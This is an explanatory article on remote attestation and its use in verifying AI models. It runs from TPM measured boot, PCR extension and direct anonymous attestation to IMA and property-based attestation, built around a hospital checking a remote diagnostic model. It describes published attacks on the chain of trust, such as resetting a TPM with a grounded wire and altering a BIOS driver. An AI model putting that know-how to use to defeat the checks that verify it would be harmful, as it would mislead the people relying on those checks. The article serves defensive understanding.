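# Remote attestation for machine learning: from measured boot to verifiable AI computation

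## What remote attestation is, and the question put to it about AI models

Remote attestation is a protocol in which a computer sends signed evidence of its software to a distant party that cannot inspect the machine. Work on it for commercial computers began around 1999, when an industry alliance started designing the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip for PCs that records what the machine boots. Cloud providers now offer attestation for programs inside trusted execution environments (TEEs), areas of memory that the processor isolates from the host's operating system. Over the past decade, researchers have also applied attestation to machine learning, to identify an AI model and what happened to it.

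Suppose a hospital sends patients' scans to a diagnostic model in another company's data centre. The developer has published the model's score on a named test. The hospital wants to know whether the model analysing its scans is an unaltered copy of the one that was tested.

The hospital could ask the company, but it would have no more reason to believe the answer than it already had to trust the company. *Attestation* (Guttman, Herzog and colleagues, 2008), a report by the research organisation MITRE for the US National Security Agency, defines attestation as making a claim about a target to an appraiser and supplying evidence for it. The report requires the evidence to come from something separate from the target, because believing a machine about its own trustworthiness assumes that the machine is trustworthy. Remote attestation therefore needs a component that the machine's owner cannot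 easily corrupt, and four pieces of cryptography.

### Hashes, signatures, certificates and nonces

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. The common function SHA-256 returns 256 bits whether the input is a one-line script or a model of several hundred gigabytes. According to *Cryptographic hash function*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, an approved function is one-way, meaning that nobody can feasibly find an input that produces an output chosen in advance. It is also collision-resistant, meaning that nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same output. A hash can therefore identify the exact contents of a file. In attestation, a hash recorded as the identity of code or data is called a measurement. If two copies of a model differ by one rounded number, their hashes look unrelated, and a reader can't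 tell from either hash whether the model diagnoses well.

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer keeps a private key *sk* and computes σ = Sign(*sk*, *m*) for a message *m*. Anyone with the matching public key *pk* can run Verify(*pk*, *m*, σ), which succeeds only if the message is unchanged and the signature came from the holder of *sk*. Some attestation systems instead use a message authentication code, which provides a similar check with one secret key that both sides hold.

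These guarantees depend on mathematical problems that are believed to be hard but may turn out not to be. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name any algorithms, so it is unclear whether the signatures in current attestation hardware are affected. NIST's post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics, are not affected.

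A valid signature proves little if the verifier does not know whose key made it. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular holder. In a certificate chain, the chip manufacturer's root key signs a certificate for an intermediate key, which signs one for the key inside an individual chip. A verifier that stores only the root public key can check each certificate in turn and then accept a signature from a chip it has no record of. It must also check that the manufacturer has not revoked any certificate in the chain.

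The last component is the nonce, a fresh random number that the verifier sends and the signed report must include. Without it, a dishonest operator could record a good report, change the software and keep replaying the old report. A signed report that contains the nonce must have been signed after the verifier generated that number.

### One exchange, step by step

*Attestation Mechanisms for Trusted Execution Environments Demystified* (Ménétrey, Göttel and colleagues, 2022) describes a generic workflow. Before the attestation exchange, developers compile and measure the application on their own premises, then ship it to a machine they do not trust. That measurement becomes the reference value, the hash that a verifier checks for.

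1. Challenge. The verifier draws a random nonce *n* and sends it to the server.
2. Measurement. A protected component of the server computes *h* = H(software). In many designs it did so when the software started, and now only reads out the stored value.
3. Signature. The same component, or another that trusts it, computes σ = Sign(*sk*, (*h*, *n*)). The server returns *h*, *n*, σ and the certificates.
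4. Comparison. The verifier checks that the certificates lead to a root it already trusts, that the signature is valid, that *n* is the number it sent and that *h* is among its reference values.
5. Decision. The party that wanted to know applies its own policy and sends the patient's scan, or does not.

In practice, the hospital also has to be sure that it is talking to the machine described in the attestation report. Ménétrey and colleagues therefore have the attested program put key material into the evidence, and the two sides use that material to set up an encrypted channel that ends inside the TEE.

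The usual names for the parties come from *RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published in January 2023. Its formal status is Informational, which places it outside the standards track, though people often call it a standard. It defines roles and messages but doesn't specify a wire protocol.

| Role | Task | Holder in the hospital's case |
|---|---|---|
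| Attester | Produces evidence about itself | The server that runs the model |
| Verifier | Appraises the evidence and issues a result | A checking service at the hospital or at a firm it trusts |
| Relying party | Acts on the result | The hospital |
| Endorser | Vouches for the attester's ability to measure and sign | The chip manufacturer |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the expected measurements | The developer of the model or its software |

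One organisation may hold several roles, and the messages can take different routes. In what Birkholz and colleagues call the passport model, the attester collects a result from the verifier and shows it to whoever asks. In the background-check model, the relying party receives the raw evidence and forwards it to the verifier. Their document includes a machine-learning case in which the relying party is a manufacturer that wants to keep its model secret, so it makes the customer's device attest before releasing the model or the decryption key. The hospital's case is the reverse, since the customer wants evidence from the owner's side, and this changes who has a motive to cheat.

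Every such arrangement depends on a component that nothing measures, called a root of trust. Birkholz and colleagues give a three-layer example in which read-only memory measures the bootloader and the bootloader measures the operating system's kernel. The read-only memory is the root of trust, and the verifier accepts it because the manufacturer endorses it.

### Recording a boot and blocking one

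The layered example is a case of measured boot, which people often confuse with secure boot. *Secure Boot and Authenticated Boot Processes*, from the book *Trusted Computing Platforms*, explains the difference, using the early TPM term "authenticated boot" for measured boot. An authenticated boot can leave the machine in any state, but the chip records that state and can report it. In a secure boot, the machine compares each stage with what it expects and cancels the boot if they differ. Measured boot will therefore start malware and record that it did so, but someone else has to read the record and act on it.

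Secure boot has the opposite gap. *Guidance for Managing UEFI Secure Boot* (US National Security Agency, 2025) describes the version now common on PCs as a local enforcement mechanism that checks boot code against lists of allowed and forbidden signers and hashes. Apart from commands that query its configuration, it has no means to attest its state to an outside party. The TPM can record that configuration and include it in a signed report, but TPM attestation also works with Secure Boot switched off. The agency warns that some administrators see one in use and assume that the other is active too. If a supplier assures the hospital that its servers "use secure boot", it is describing what those servers refuse to start, without giving the hospital any evidence to check.

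### The hospital's question, taken apart

A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training sets these numbers by adjusting them over many passes through data. Developers frequently use fine-tuning, which means starting from somebody else's weights and adjusting them on data for a particular task. Evaluation means running the finished model on a set of test cases and scoring the results. Inference means using the model on new inputs, such as an incoming scan.

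The hospital asked one question, but it takes four links to answer it.

*Training run to weights.* Did these weights come from the training run and data that the developer describes? The hospital did not ask this explicitly, but it needs the answer because a developer who trained on the test cases can report a high score for a poor model.

*Weights to test result.* Did the published score come from running every case of the named test on these weights, with the correct scoring code?

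Comparing file hashes is enough to check whether the weights deployed on the server are the ones that were tested. The check is strict, however. Companies often compress weights to a lower numerical precision before deploying them, which changes the hash even if the model's diagnoses hardly differ.

*Deployed weights to the answer received.* Did the deployed model compute this answer from this scan? A server can hold the right model file but use a different one to answer. In *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (2026), Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues describe a client who wants to be sure that the provider did not route the request to a smaller, less capable model. They also point out that an attacker may replace the weights in memory after the measurement, which a report on the server's starting state will not reveal. *Verifiable and Confidential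 DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) similarly explains that attestation on small devices certifies the installed software but does not guarantee anything about what the device then computes.

If each stage yields signed evidence, hashes can link the stages. With H as the hash function and *W* as the weights, evidence from training would bind H(data), H(training code) and H(*W*); evidence from the test would bind H(*W*), H(test) and the score; and evidence from the server would bind H(*W*), H(scan) and H(answer). The verifier checks each signature and then checks that H(*W*) is the same at every stage. *Security for AI with Confidential Computing*, a talk by Bursell, the director of an industry consortium for TEEs, sketches a chain of this kind from data sets to answers. Comparing the hashes is easy, but producing trustworthy evidence at each stage is difficult. If even one stage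 is missing, the verifier could hold a valid test certificate for one model and a valid server report for another.

Unlike in the generic exchange, training and testing may finish months before the hospital gets involved, so the hospital cannot send them a nonce. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026), a framework for attesting large generative models, adds an initiator, who requests the operation and supplies the challenge when freshness matters. The initiator later gives the evidence to regulators or customers, who use it to check an operation they did not witness.

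### Four questions, and what scope creep means

Four questions help to read any attestation, whatever hardware produced it.

The measurement may be a hash of a boot program, a whole virtual machine, a weight file or a single answer. In each case, the hash only identifies the object. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on one family of TEEs, calls the measurement "an identity, not a behavioural assertion", and notes that attestation does not prove that the code is correct or secure.

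The nonce dates a report's signature but not the measurements inside it. Birkholz and colleagues caution that these values may have originated long before the signing, and that a machine's state can change immediately afterwards. For this reason, Guttman and colleagues made fresh information the first of their five principles, which holds that evidence should reflect the running system. A file on disk or a start-up record may no longer do so.

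A verifier needs to know both who signed an attestation and who supplied the reference values it is compared against. The signature may trace back to a chip manufacturer while the reference values come from the developer the hospital wants to check. Imamura (2026) examines this problem for secret software in *Attestable Audit*. A verifier that cannot obtain the program cannot compute the expected hash, so it learns only that something with the reported hash is running and must trust the developer for the rest. Imamura adds that a developer can run many audits and show only the favourable ones, each with a valid signature.

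The word "attestation" can mislead readers because it has two senses. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, part of a security guide, defines it as technical assurance about relevant properties of a system, such as a model's performance, fairness or robustness. In RFC 9334, it means evidence about a machine's state and configuration. A hospital that receives evidence in the RFC 9334 sense but reads it in RAND's sense will conclude that the model is fair, though nobody measured its fairness. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) separates the two senses in the case of grant evaluation, where attestation can show that the approved model marked a proposal, but a badly trained model or a flawed marking scheme would pass the same check.

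Scope creep is growth in what people say an attestation shows, beyond what the machine measured and signed. In *What measured boot and trusted boot means for Linux* (2020), Bursell described the temptation to call a machine a "trusted system" once it passes its boot checks, when the most anyone can assert is that the measured layers were the expected ones. In the hospital's case, the signed fact might be that a server started this morning from a disk image with a certain hash. A salesman could restate that as "the server runs our tested model", and then as "verified diagnostic AI" in a brochure, without any new measurement. Claims can also grow legitimately. If engineers extend the evidence so that it covers the weight file and ties each of the model's answers to that file, the supplier can justifiably claim more, and the answers to the first three questions will have changed along with the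 fourth.

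## Measured boot and the Trusted Platform Module, 1999 to 2004

The earliest PCs started in a known state more or less by accident. Their start-up program, the BIOS, sat in read-only memory, and they had no hard drive for a virus to hide on, according to *'Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions* (2003) by Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge. Later PCs lost this property because they had hard drives and BIOS chips that software could rewrite. Anderson credits the modern remedy to a 1997 paper by Bill Arbaugh, Dave Farber and Jonathan Smith, which described a form of secure boot that checked each piece of start-up software before running it.

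IBM sold a stronger device, the 4758, a tamper-resistant coprocessor that stored keys and did cryptography. *A Security Assessment of Trusted Platform Modules* (Sparks, 2007) explains that it offered many of the features the TPM later had. The 4758 met level 4, the highest, of the US government standard for such hardware, but it cost far too much for an ordinary PC.

In October 1999 Compaq, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel and Microsoft founded the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance (TCPA) to specify a security component that every PC could carry. In 2003 AMD, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel and Microsoft set up its successor, the Trusted Computing Group, which still maintains the standard. The first version of the Trusted Platform Module (TPM) to reach buyers was 1.1b, dated 22 February 2002. According to Anderson, IBM sold ThinkPad laptops with a TPM chip from May 2002, though some histories date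 the first deployment to 2003. The introduction to the Trusted Computing Group's *TCPA Main Specification* (2002) states that the design "does not in itself convert a platform into a secure computing environment".

### A boot, stage by stage

The TPM is a passive component that responds to commands from software. It cannot read the computer's memory or stop a program from starting, so other code has to do the measuring. The specification therefore divides the root of trust between the code that runs first after power-on, normally a block of the BIOS, and the TPM, which stores and reports the measurements sent by that code and its successors. A verifier can detect misbehaviour in the rest of the supporting software, but nobody can detect it in either root.

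On a PC of the period, a measured boot went like this:

1. The first block of BIOS code hashes the rest of the BIOS, sends the hash to the TPM and hands over control.
2. The BIOS hashes the firmware on any adapter cards, sends those hashes and runs that firmware.
3. The BIOS hashes the bootloader, sends the hash and starts the bootloader.
4. The bootloader hashes the operating system's kernel, sends the hash and starts the kernel.

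The kernel can then measure programs, a step researchers made practical from 2004. Each stage records the next component's hash in the TPM before running that component. A malicious bootloader can report a false hash for the kernel, but the BIOS has already recorded the bootloader's own hash.

### The extend rule

The TPM keeps these measurements in platform configuration registers (PCRs). Version 1.1b requires at least 16 of them. Each holds 160 bits, the output length of the hash function SHA-1, and starts at 0 when the machine powers on. No command writes a chosen value into a register. Software can only extend it:

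PCR_new = H(PCR_old || measurement)

Here || means joining two strings end to end. The specification gives two reasons for the rule. The chip has no good way to identify who sent a measurement, so if software could overwrite a register, malware could erase the hash that exposes it and write a harmless one in its place. The chip also has little memory, and the rule lets a single register represent any number of measurements.

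A toy hash shows how each measurement changes the register. Let H(a || b) be the remainder when 31a + b is divided by 97, and let the register start at 0. Suppose the BIOS measures as 12, the bootloader as 40 and the kernel as 7. The first extension gives 31 × 0 + 12 = 12. The second gives 31 × 12 + 40 = 412, which leaves a remainder of 24, and the third gives 31 × 24 + 7 = 751, which leaves 72.

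| Measurements, in order | After the first | After the second | After the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 40, 7 | 12 | 24 | 72 |
| 40, 12, 7 | 40 | 88 | 19 |
| 12, 41, 7 | 12 | 25 | 6 |

Swapping two components or slightly altering one changes the result. If the bootloader is a tampered copy that measures as 41, the register holds 25 when the malware takes control. The malware can add further measurements, but no command lets it return the register to 12.

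With the toy hash, it could still cheat by sending 73 instead of 7, because 31 × 25 + 73 = 848, which leaves a remainder of 72, the same value as the honest boot. A real hash function resists such deliberate collisions. An attacker would need around 2^160 attempts to bring a 160-bit register to a value fixed in advance. SHA-1 has since weakened, and in 2017 researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. That lets an attacker prepare a matching pair of files, but not bring a register to a value the attacker did not choose. Later TPMs also support SHA-256.

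An entry therefore stays in the register until the register resets, which should happen only when the whole machine restarts. Turning the TPM off doesn't help the malware either, because the specification requires even a disabled chip to keep recording.

### The registers and the event log

Designers spread the measurements over several registers so that a verifier can see which part of the system changed. *PCR Boot Events*, from the documentation of the open-source networking project strongSwan, lists the register assignments for PCs with a conventional BIOS. TianoCore's *TCG Trusted Boot Chain in EDK II* lists the assignments for UEFI, the firmware standard that replaced BIOS.

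| Register | Conventional BIOS | UEFI firmware |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | First boot code, BIOS, built-in adapter firmware | The same, plus early firmware drivers |
| 1 | Platform configuration | Platform configuration |
| 2 | Adapter firmware | UEFI drivers and applications |
| 3 | Adapter configuration and data | Driver and application configuration and data |
| 4 | Bootloader code and boot attempts | Boot manager code and boot attempts |
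| 5 | Bootloader configuration and data | Boot manager configuration and data, partition table |
| 6 | Sleep and wake events | Manufacturer's own use |
| 7 | Manufacturer's own use | Secure Boot policy |

In the conventional-BIOS scheme, registers 8 to 15 are assigned to the operating system. Registers 17 to 22, which later chips added, are used for the late-launch mechanism described below. The firmware's registers, 0 to 7, do not record files that programs open after the boot, so in the hospital's case the model's weights would not appear in them.

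A register value is hard to interpret alone because one hash represents a whole sequence of measurements, so the machine also keeps an event log that lists each component and its measurement in order. The verifier starts from 0, extends with each entry in the log, and compares the result with the value the TPM signed. If malware changes the tampered bootloader's entry from 41 to 40, replaying the log gives 72, but the TPM reports 6. The log can be stored in unprotected memory because overwriting it can make an attestation fail but cannot make a false one succeed.

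The log also helps with reference values, because the verifier can look up each component separately, but a single component can still have many possible values. Bare (2006) points out in *Attestation and Trusted Computing* that if users may apply patches in any combination, the number of possible programs grows exponentially with the number of patches. Twenty optional patches to a single file allow more than a million versions, each with its own hash.

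### What a quote signs

To obtain a report, the verifier sends a nonce and names the registers it wants to see. Software on the machine passes both to the TPM with the quote command. The TPM hashes the selected register values together and signs a short structure:

σ = Sign(*sk*, (version, operation type, H(selected PCR values), nonce))

The machine returns the signature, the register values and the event log. The signature does not cover the log, so the verifier trusts the log only as far as it reproduces the signed values. The verifier also has to check which registers the quote covers, because a quote over registers 0 to 3 can be valid but leave out the bootloader.

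The nonce field can hold any 160-bit value. The specification suggests filling it with the hash of other information, so that one signature covers both that information and the state of the machine that supplied it. TEEs later provided a field for the same purpose, and much of the work on remote attestation for machine learning depends on that field.

### One unique key, and two ways to hide it

Each TPM holds an endorsement key, an RSA key pair unique to that chip. The manufacturer can certify its public half. But if the chip signed every quote with this key, any two websites could compare records and recognise the same computer. The public had already reacted badly to the serial number in Intel's Pentium III processor, and Anderson believes this reaction pushed Intel towards forming an industry alliance.

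The specification therefore reserves the endorsement key for setting up other keys. The TPM signs quotes with attestation identity keys, and its owner can create many such keys. The TPM must not use these keys to sign arbitrary data formatted as a quote, because software could then fabricate a report and have the TPM sign it.

In version 1.1b, a third party, usually called a privacy certification authority, confirms that an attestation key is inside a real TPM. It checks the credentials of the chip and the computer, then issues a certificate for the new key. The verifier sees only this certificate, but the authority knows which computer holds which key and would end the anonymity by sharing its records with the verifier. The authority must also be online whenever a user wants a new key, yet be as secure as one that normally works offline.

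Brickell, Camenisch and Chen's *Direct Anonymous Attestation* (2004) offered a scheme that does not rely on the third party's discretion. Bare describes it in two phases. In the first, which happens once, the TPM generates a secret *f* and sends an issuer a disguised form of it, with a proof that it built the disguise correctly. The issuer confirms that the chip is genuine and signs the disguised secret without learning *f*. From then on, the TPM uses *f* to sign its attestation keys and gives each verifier a zero-knowledge proof that it holds the issuer's signature on *f*, which reveals nothing beyond the truth of that claim. The verifier learns that a genuine TPM made the signature but cannot tell which one, even with the issuer's help.

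Each signature also carries a pseudonym, which in simplified form is *N* = ζ^*f* mod Γ, where *f* is the chip's secret, Γ is a large prime and ζ is a number that both sides can check. If the chip uses a new random ζ each time, nobody can link two signatures. If it derives ζ from the verifier's name, *N* is the same at every visit, so a shop can recognise a returning machine but cannot match it with another shop's records. Brickell and colleagues let the user and the verifier choose between the two. If somebody extracts a chip's secret and publishes it, the verifier can raise ζ to that secret and reject any signature with a matching *N*. This check does not detect the use of a secret that was extracted but never published.

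The Trusted Computing Group adopted the scheme in version 1.2 of the TPM. In *Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA)*, Smyth, Ryan and Chen (2008) later found a weakness that corrupt administrators could exploit to violate users' privacy.

This machinery was developed well before it was used. In October 2002, David Safford of IBM Research wrote in *Clarifying Misinformation on TCPA* that IBM had never recorded any endorsement keys because no customer had asked it to. IBM's chips could sign and seal data, but IBM did not yet support the certification needed to prove to outsiders that a signature came from a real TPM.

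### Whom the chip serves

The public debate was about who would control the PC. Besides signing quotes, a TPM can seal data, which means encrypting it and releasing it only when chosen registers hold chosen values. Anderson argued that sealing and attestation together would transfer control of a computer from its owner to the makers of its software. Film studios could release a film only to players that enforced their terms, but he expected lock-in to matter more. A law firm with protected documents from a thousand clients would need each client's permission to switch to a rival word processor, so its current supplier could raise prices. Richard Stallman, founder of the Free Software Foundation, called the technology "treacherous computing". By 2015 he considered the TPMs then in PCs harmless because the industry had failed to use them to enforce copying restrictions, but he later decided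 that TPM 2.0 was the threat he had warned about.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, criticized attestation itself. Websites at the time could not reliably tell which program a visitor was using. When some online banks required Microsoft's browser, customers got around the requirement by setting other browsers to identify themselves as Microsoft's. In *Trusted Computing*, Schoen (2003) argued that this uncertainty protects customers and competition, and that attestation would remove it. An owner can decline to attest but cannot make the TPM give a false answer.

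Seth Schoen's remedy was an "owner override". Boing Boing's *Making tru​sted computing safe for Democracy* (2002) had already publicised the idea, after developers of trusted computing asked its critics for an alternative. The override would let owners who were physically at the machine make the TPM sign any software state they chose. A virus could not do this, so a remote party would still detect changes that the owner didn't know about. Schoen accepted that, with the override, game companies could not use attestation to stop cheats and nobody could trust a calculation done on a stranger's computer.

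Safford, who wrote in a personal capacity, replied that critics had confused the TPM with copy protection and with Microsoft's Palladium, a separate plan for a protected part of Windows. He objected especially to Anderson's description of a chip that controls the boot and checks lists of approved hardware. The published specification supports Safford on this point, and the 2003 edition of Anderson's FAQ calls the chip a passive monitor, though it says that the first design had supervised the boot. Safford also pointed out that owners could disable or unplug IBM's chip. Anderson and Schoen answered that this is little help to owners if their bank then refuses to deal with them.

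The companies also made promises about conduct. Intel drafted a policy on owners' choice and control. In *EFF Comments on LT Policy on Owner/User Choice and Control 0.8* (2003), Schoen called its practices useful but unable to prevent abuse. The Trusted Computing Group published design principles, and EFF (2004) replied that such principles should shape the technology from the start and that existing TPM features could "readily be abused". A commentator at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2003) could not decide between Schoen's owner override and a law forbidding misuse of attestation, and guessed that lawyers would favour the law and technologists the override. In *Give TCPA an Owner Override*, Schoen reported that the companies were resisting his idea, and it never entered the standard.

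The dispute looks different to the hospital, a third party that distrusts the machine's owner. With an owner override, the company could run a cheaper model while its TPM signed a report describing the tested one, and the hospital would not know. Bare considered a similar case in 2006, noting that a firm renting out computing capacity may want to limit its own privileges so that customers will trust it with their data. Schoen's objection is still a good one for a personal computer whose owner is a bank's customer, but a customer renting a server needs evidence that the server's owner cannot falsify.

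Safford defended the TPM by arguing that it was a poor tool for copy protection, because its designers had never tried to make it withstand physical attack by its owner. If that is so, its quotes are also weak evidence when the party being checked is a data-centre company that has the hardware on its own premises.

### Resetting the chip

In *OSLO* (2007), Bernhard Kauer of the Technical University of Dresden set out three conditions for trusting a chain of measurements and found violations of all three. The first code to run must be trustworthy and protected from replacement; resetting the registers must pass control to trusted code; and all code must be hashed before it runs.

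Kauer examined the three publicly available bootloaders that supported a TPM and found a gap in each. One hashed the main part of the Linux kernel but not the setup code that runs before it. Another read the kernel from disk twice, once to load it and once to hash it, so an attacker who controlled the disk or the network could supply a different file the second time. The third didn't record its own code when it started from a hard disk, so the register meant for that code stayed at zero.

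Resetting the registers was not much harder. In July 2004 Kauer and his colleagues had found a version 1.1 TPM that software could reset by setting one bit, while the rest of the computer kept running. Most TPMs sat on a slow connection called the Low Pin Count bus, which has a separate reset line. For other chips, he used a wire to connect the reset pin to ground, which returned all the registers to their starting values. In the toy example, the tampered machine's register goes from 6 back to 0. The malware then sends 12, 40 and 7, the register reaches 72, and the TPM signs a genuine quote for a boot that never took place. Sparks independently repeated the attack with three inches of wire on a version 1.1b chip in an IBM desktop.

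Kauer showed that the first piece of code could also be replaced. He used an HP business notebook that had a version 1.2 TPM and a BIOS that accepted updates without checking a signature. He changed a single bit in the BIOS's TPM driver, which then returned an error instead of passing commands to the chip. After a restart, the TPM was on and its registers were empty, so any software could fill them with good values.

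Kauer acknowledges that the Trusted Computing Group never promised protection against hardware attacks. He also notes that no product in 2007 used version 1.1 chips for attestation or sealing, so the reset bug did little practical harm at the time. Neither point helps a verifier who distrusts the machine's operator.

### Late launch

Kauer proposed to stop relying on the BIOS and the bootloader. Newer AMD and Intel processors had an instruction, skinit on AMD and senter on Intel, that starts a new chain of measurements while the computer is running. Engineers call this a late launch, or a dynamic root of trust. In one uninterruptible operation, the processor puts itself into a known state, loads a small program, has the TPM reset register 17 and extend it with the program's hash, and runs the program.

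The starting value of register 17 defeats the wire attack. An ordinary reset sets registers 0 to 16 to 0 but sets register 17 to −1, which means all its bits are ones. Only special signals from the processor and chipset can set it to 0. After a late launch it therefore holds

PCR17 = H(0 || H(loader))

and an attacker who resets the chip with a wire has to start from −1, with no feasible way to reach that value.

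Kauer's own loader, OSLO, was the first public one to use AMD's instruction. It had 1,534 lines of code, against 19,600 for the common bootloader GRUB, so there was much less to inspect for mistakes. His compact hashing code took 0.315 seconds to hash a Linux kernel and its start-up files, compared with 0.084 for an optimised version, but the difference hardly matters in a boot that takes minutes.

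Late launch still requires trust that the processor and chipset work as their makers describe. The BIOS still supplies tables that the operating system relies on and code that runs in a privileged processor mode, and Kauer recommends measuring both. OSLO did not yet stop malicious devices from writing directly to memory. Earlier researchers had described how someone who could inject signals on the bus might imitate a late launch.

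### What a valid quote supports

A valid quote means "this server is running this software", as people tend to read it, only if all of Kauer's conditions hold, nothing in memory has changed since the last measurement, and the TPM is in the server at the other end of the connection. The cuckoo attack violates the last condition by using a TPM in another machine. Without these assumptions, a verifier that has checked the certificate, the nonce and the log can conclude only that a TPM whose key the certifier vouches for signed the register values after the verifier chose the nonce, and that those values result from extending the logged measurements in order from the registers' starting values.

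## From boot code to running programs and their properties, 2004 to 2011

A server's boot measurements stop once its kernel is running. By then the machine has started a few components in a fixed order. Afterward it loads hundreds of programs, libraries and scripts in an unpredictable order. If an intruder replaces one of these, a quote over the boot registers still contains the same values.

Sailer, Zhang and colleagues at IBM (2004) continued the chain in *Design and Implementation of a TCG-based Integrity Measurement Architecture*. They modified the Linux kernel to measure code as it loads. Their Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) took under 5,000 lines of kernel code and needed no special hardware except a TPM. Linux adopted a version of it in 2009.

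### Measuring programs as they load

IMA takes measurements in three situations. Before the kernel maps a program or shared library into memory as executable code, it computes the SHA-1 hash of the whole file. The kernel also hashes each kernel module in memory, just before linking it in, so that a flaw in the loading tool cannot falsify the measurement. The kernel treats a script as an ordinary file, so the interpreter that reads the script has to request the measurement. Sailer and colleagues changed the bash shell to do this and left other interpreters, such as Perl, for later.

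Before the code can run, the kernel appends each new hash to an ordered list in its own memory and extends a PCR with that hash. The list begins with an entry for the boot, which links the kernel's measurements to those made during boot. A verifier checks the list against a quote, just as it checks the boot event log.

An administrator with full privileges could try to bypass the measurements, for instance by writing directly to the disk or kernel memory. IMA lets such an attempt proceed but extends the register with a random number, which it then discards. No list can then reproduce the register's value, so every attestation fails until the machine restarts. The kernel does the same if someone opens a script for writing while an interpreter that had it measured is still using it.

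Hashing every file at every use would slow the machine down, so the kernel keeps a record of the files it has measured and rehashes a file only if it may have changed. On a 2.4 GHz Pentium, a check on an unchanged file added 0.08 microseconds, and more than 99.9% of checks were of this kind. Adding a new entry took about 5.4 milliseconds, nearly all of it spent updating the TPM and the list. Hashing ran at about 80 megabytes per second.

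The lists were short, with about 250 entries on a typical web server and 500 to 600 on a desktop machine after a week. A rival design called Terra hashed a virtual machine's disk block by block, which produced about 20 megabytes of hashes for a 4-gigabyte partition, and the verifier could not tell from a changed block which program had changed. IMA's entries correspond to files, so a changed hash can be traced to a particular file. When Sailer and colleagues attacked a test machine with a rootkit, a package of tools that hides an intruder, the list contained the system's logging program at entry 110 and again, with a different hash, at entry 525.

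### Appraising the list

Once the list has matched the quote, the verifier must still decide whether each of those 250 hashes is acceptable. Sailer and colleagues proposed comparing every entry with a database of known values. An unknown hash may belong to malware, a new release, or a harmless program missing from the database. One distrusted entry usually makes the whole machine untrusted, because on an ordinary system any process may be able to interfere with another.

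Updates make the database hard to maintain. When a supplier fixes a security hole in a common library, the library's hash changes. Until the verifier adds the new hash, it rejects machines that installed the fix and accepts those that still have the hole. *Semantic Remote Attestation* (Haldar, Chandra and Franz, 2004) predicted that owners would put off patches for this reason and that lists of approved software would always be out of date. It described the method as workable for cash machines, where one organisation controls every update, but hopeless for ordinary computers.

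Even a perfect database would not reveal every compromise. A web server with an undiscovered flaw has the same hash that its supplier published. If an attacker exploits the flaw and changes only the program's memory, without loading a new file, IMA adds nothing to the list. Sailer and colleagues assumed that measuring code is enough to describe its behaviour, but they thought their system better suited to finding integrity bugs, such as a program that needs a patch, than to full verification.

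Data was also hard to verify by its hash. In the researchers' example of an online bookshop, a verifier can know the right hash for the web server's configuration file, but an administrator can start the server with an option that makes it read another file. The database of orders changes with every sale, so it has no expected hash, and the verifier has to check which programs could have changed it instead.

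On the hospital's server, the weights would be data of the first kind, because they have a fixed hash that the developer can publish. The kernel would record the program that runs the model, but it would record the weights only if the program asked for a measurement when it opened them. The incoming scans are like the orders, since nobody can list their hashes in advance.

### Having a virtual machine check behaviour

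Haldar and colleagues argued that these problems arise because attestation identifies which program is running, while the verifier wants to know whether that program obeys some policy. The verifier therefore has to believe the supplier's claims about the program. The researchers proposed semantic remote attestation, in which a component on the attesting machine checks the program's behaviour directly and reports the result.

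That component is a language-based virtual machine, such as the one that runs Java programs. The virtual machines that cloud companies rent out are different because they imitate a whole computer. Compiled Java code keeps much of its structure, including its types and the relations between its parts, so the language-based virtual machine can analyse it before running it. It also carries out every instruction and can monitor what the program sends and receives. The remote party supplies the check as a small program, which works on any implementation of the software.

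Their first prototype was for a file-sharing network modelled on Gnutella. Members of such a network trusted one another's messages, so a malicious member could answer thousands of searches by naming a victim's computer as the source and flood it with requests. The remote server sent each member's virtual machine a program that checked whether outgoing announcements gave the sender's real network address and whether files offered in reply to searches existed on the sender's machine. Sending 5,000 messages and receiving the replies took 9.5 to 10.2 seconds with or without the checks.

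The second prototype concerned a volunteer project that searches for large prime numbers. Results varied between volunteers' machines because of differences in software and hardware. Haldar and colleagues had the virtual machine test each machine's speed and floating-point accuracy, then report the signed results, so the server could give each volunteer suitable work.

Both reports cover only a narrow property. The test on search replies establishes that a file exists but doesn't check whether its contents match its name. The accuracy test shows that a computer can calculate sines and cosines properly, not that it did the work it was later given.

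To rely on these reports, the verifier has to trust the virtual machine, its standard libraries and the operating system below them. It still identifies that software by hash, so the reference-value problem remains but covers fewer programs. The verifier also needs a check that captures the policy it cares about. Haldar and colleagues acknowledged that few existing analyses did, because researchers had concentrated on protecting a computer from the code it runs. They had no trusted hardware at the time, so their prototypes used the operating system as the root of trust.

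### Having a third party certify a property

In *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms*, from the same year, Sadeghi and Stüble of the Ruhr University in Bochum left the checking to people. They shared Anderson and Schoen's worry that a supplier or film studio could use attestation to shut out rival software. If a verifier receives exact hashes, the easiest policy is to accept a few mainstream systems and refuse everything else, including Linux. An attacker can also use exact hashes to work out which flaws to try. And if an owner has sealed data to one set of register values, an ordinary patch makes the data unreadable.

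They proposed that a machine should attest a property, such as keeping its processes strictly separate, without revealing which software provides it. Ideally, a component on the machine would work out its properties automatically. Sadeghi and Stüble considered this difficult or impossible in practice, partly because even the companies that wanted such guarantees could not state them formally. They therefore introduced a trusted third party that evaluates a configuration *S* in advance and signs a property certificate:

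cert = Sign(*sk*_TTP, (*S*, *P*))

where *P* is the property. In the simplest version, an extended TPM receives the certificate, the property that the verifier wants and a nonce *n*. It checks the third party's signature, confirms that *S* matches its own registers, and signs (*P*, *n*). The verifier never sees *S*.

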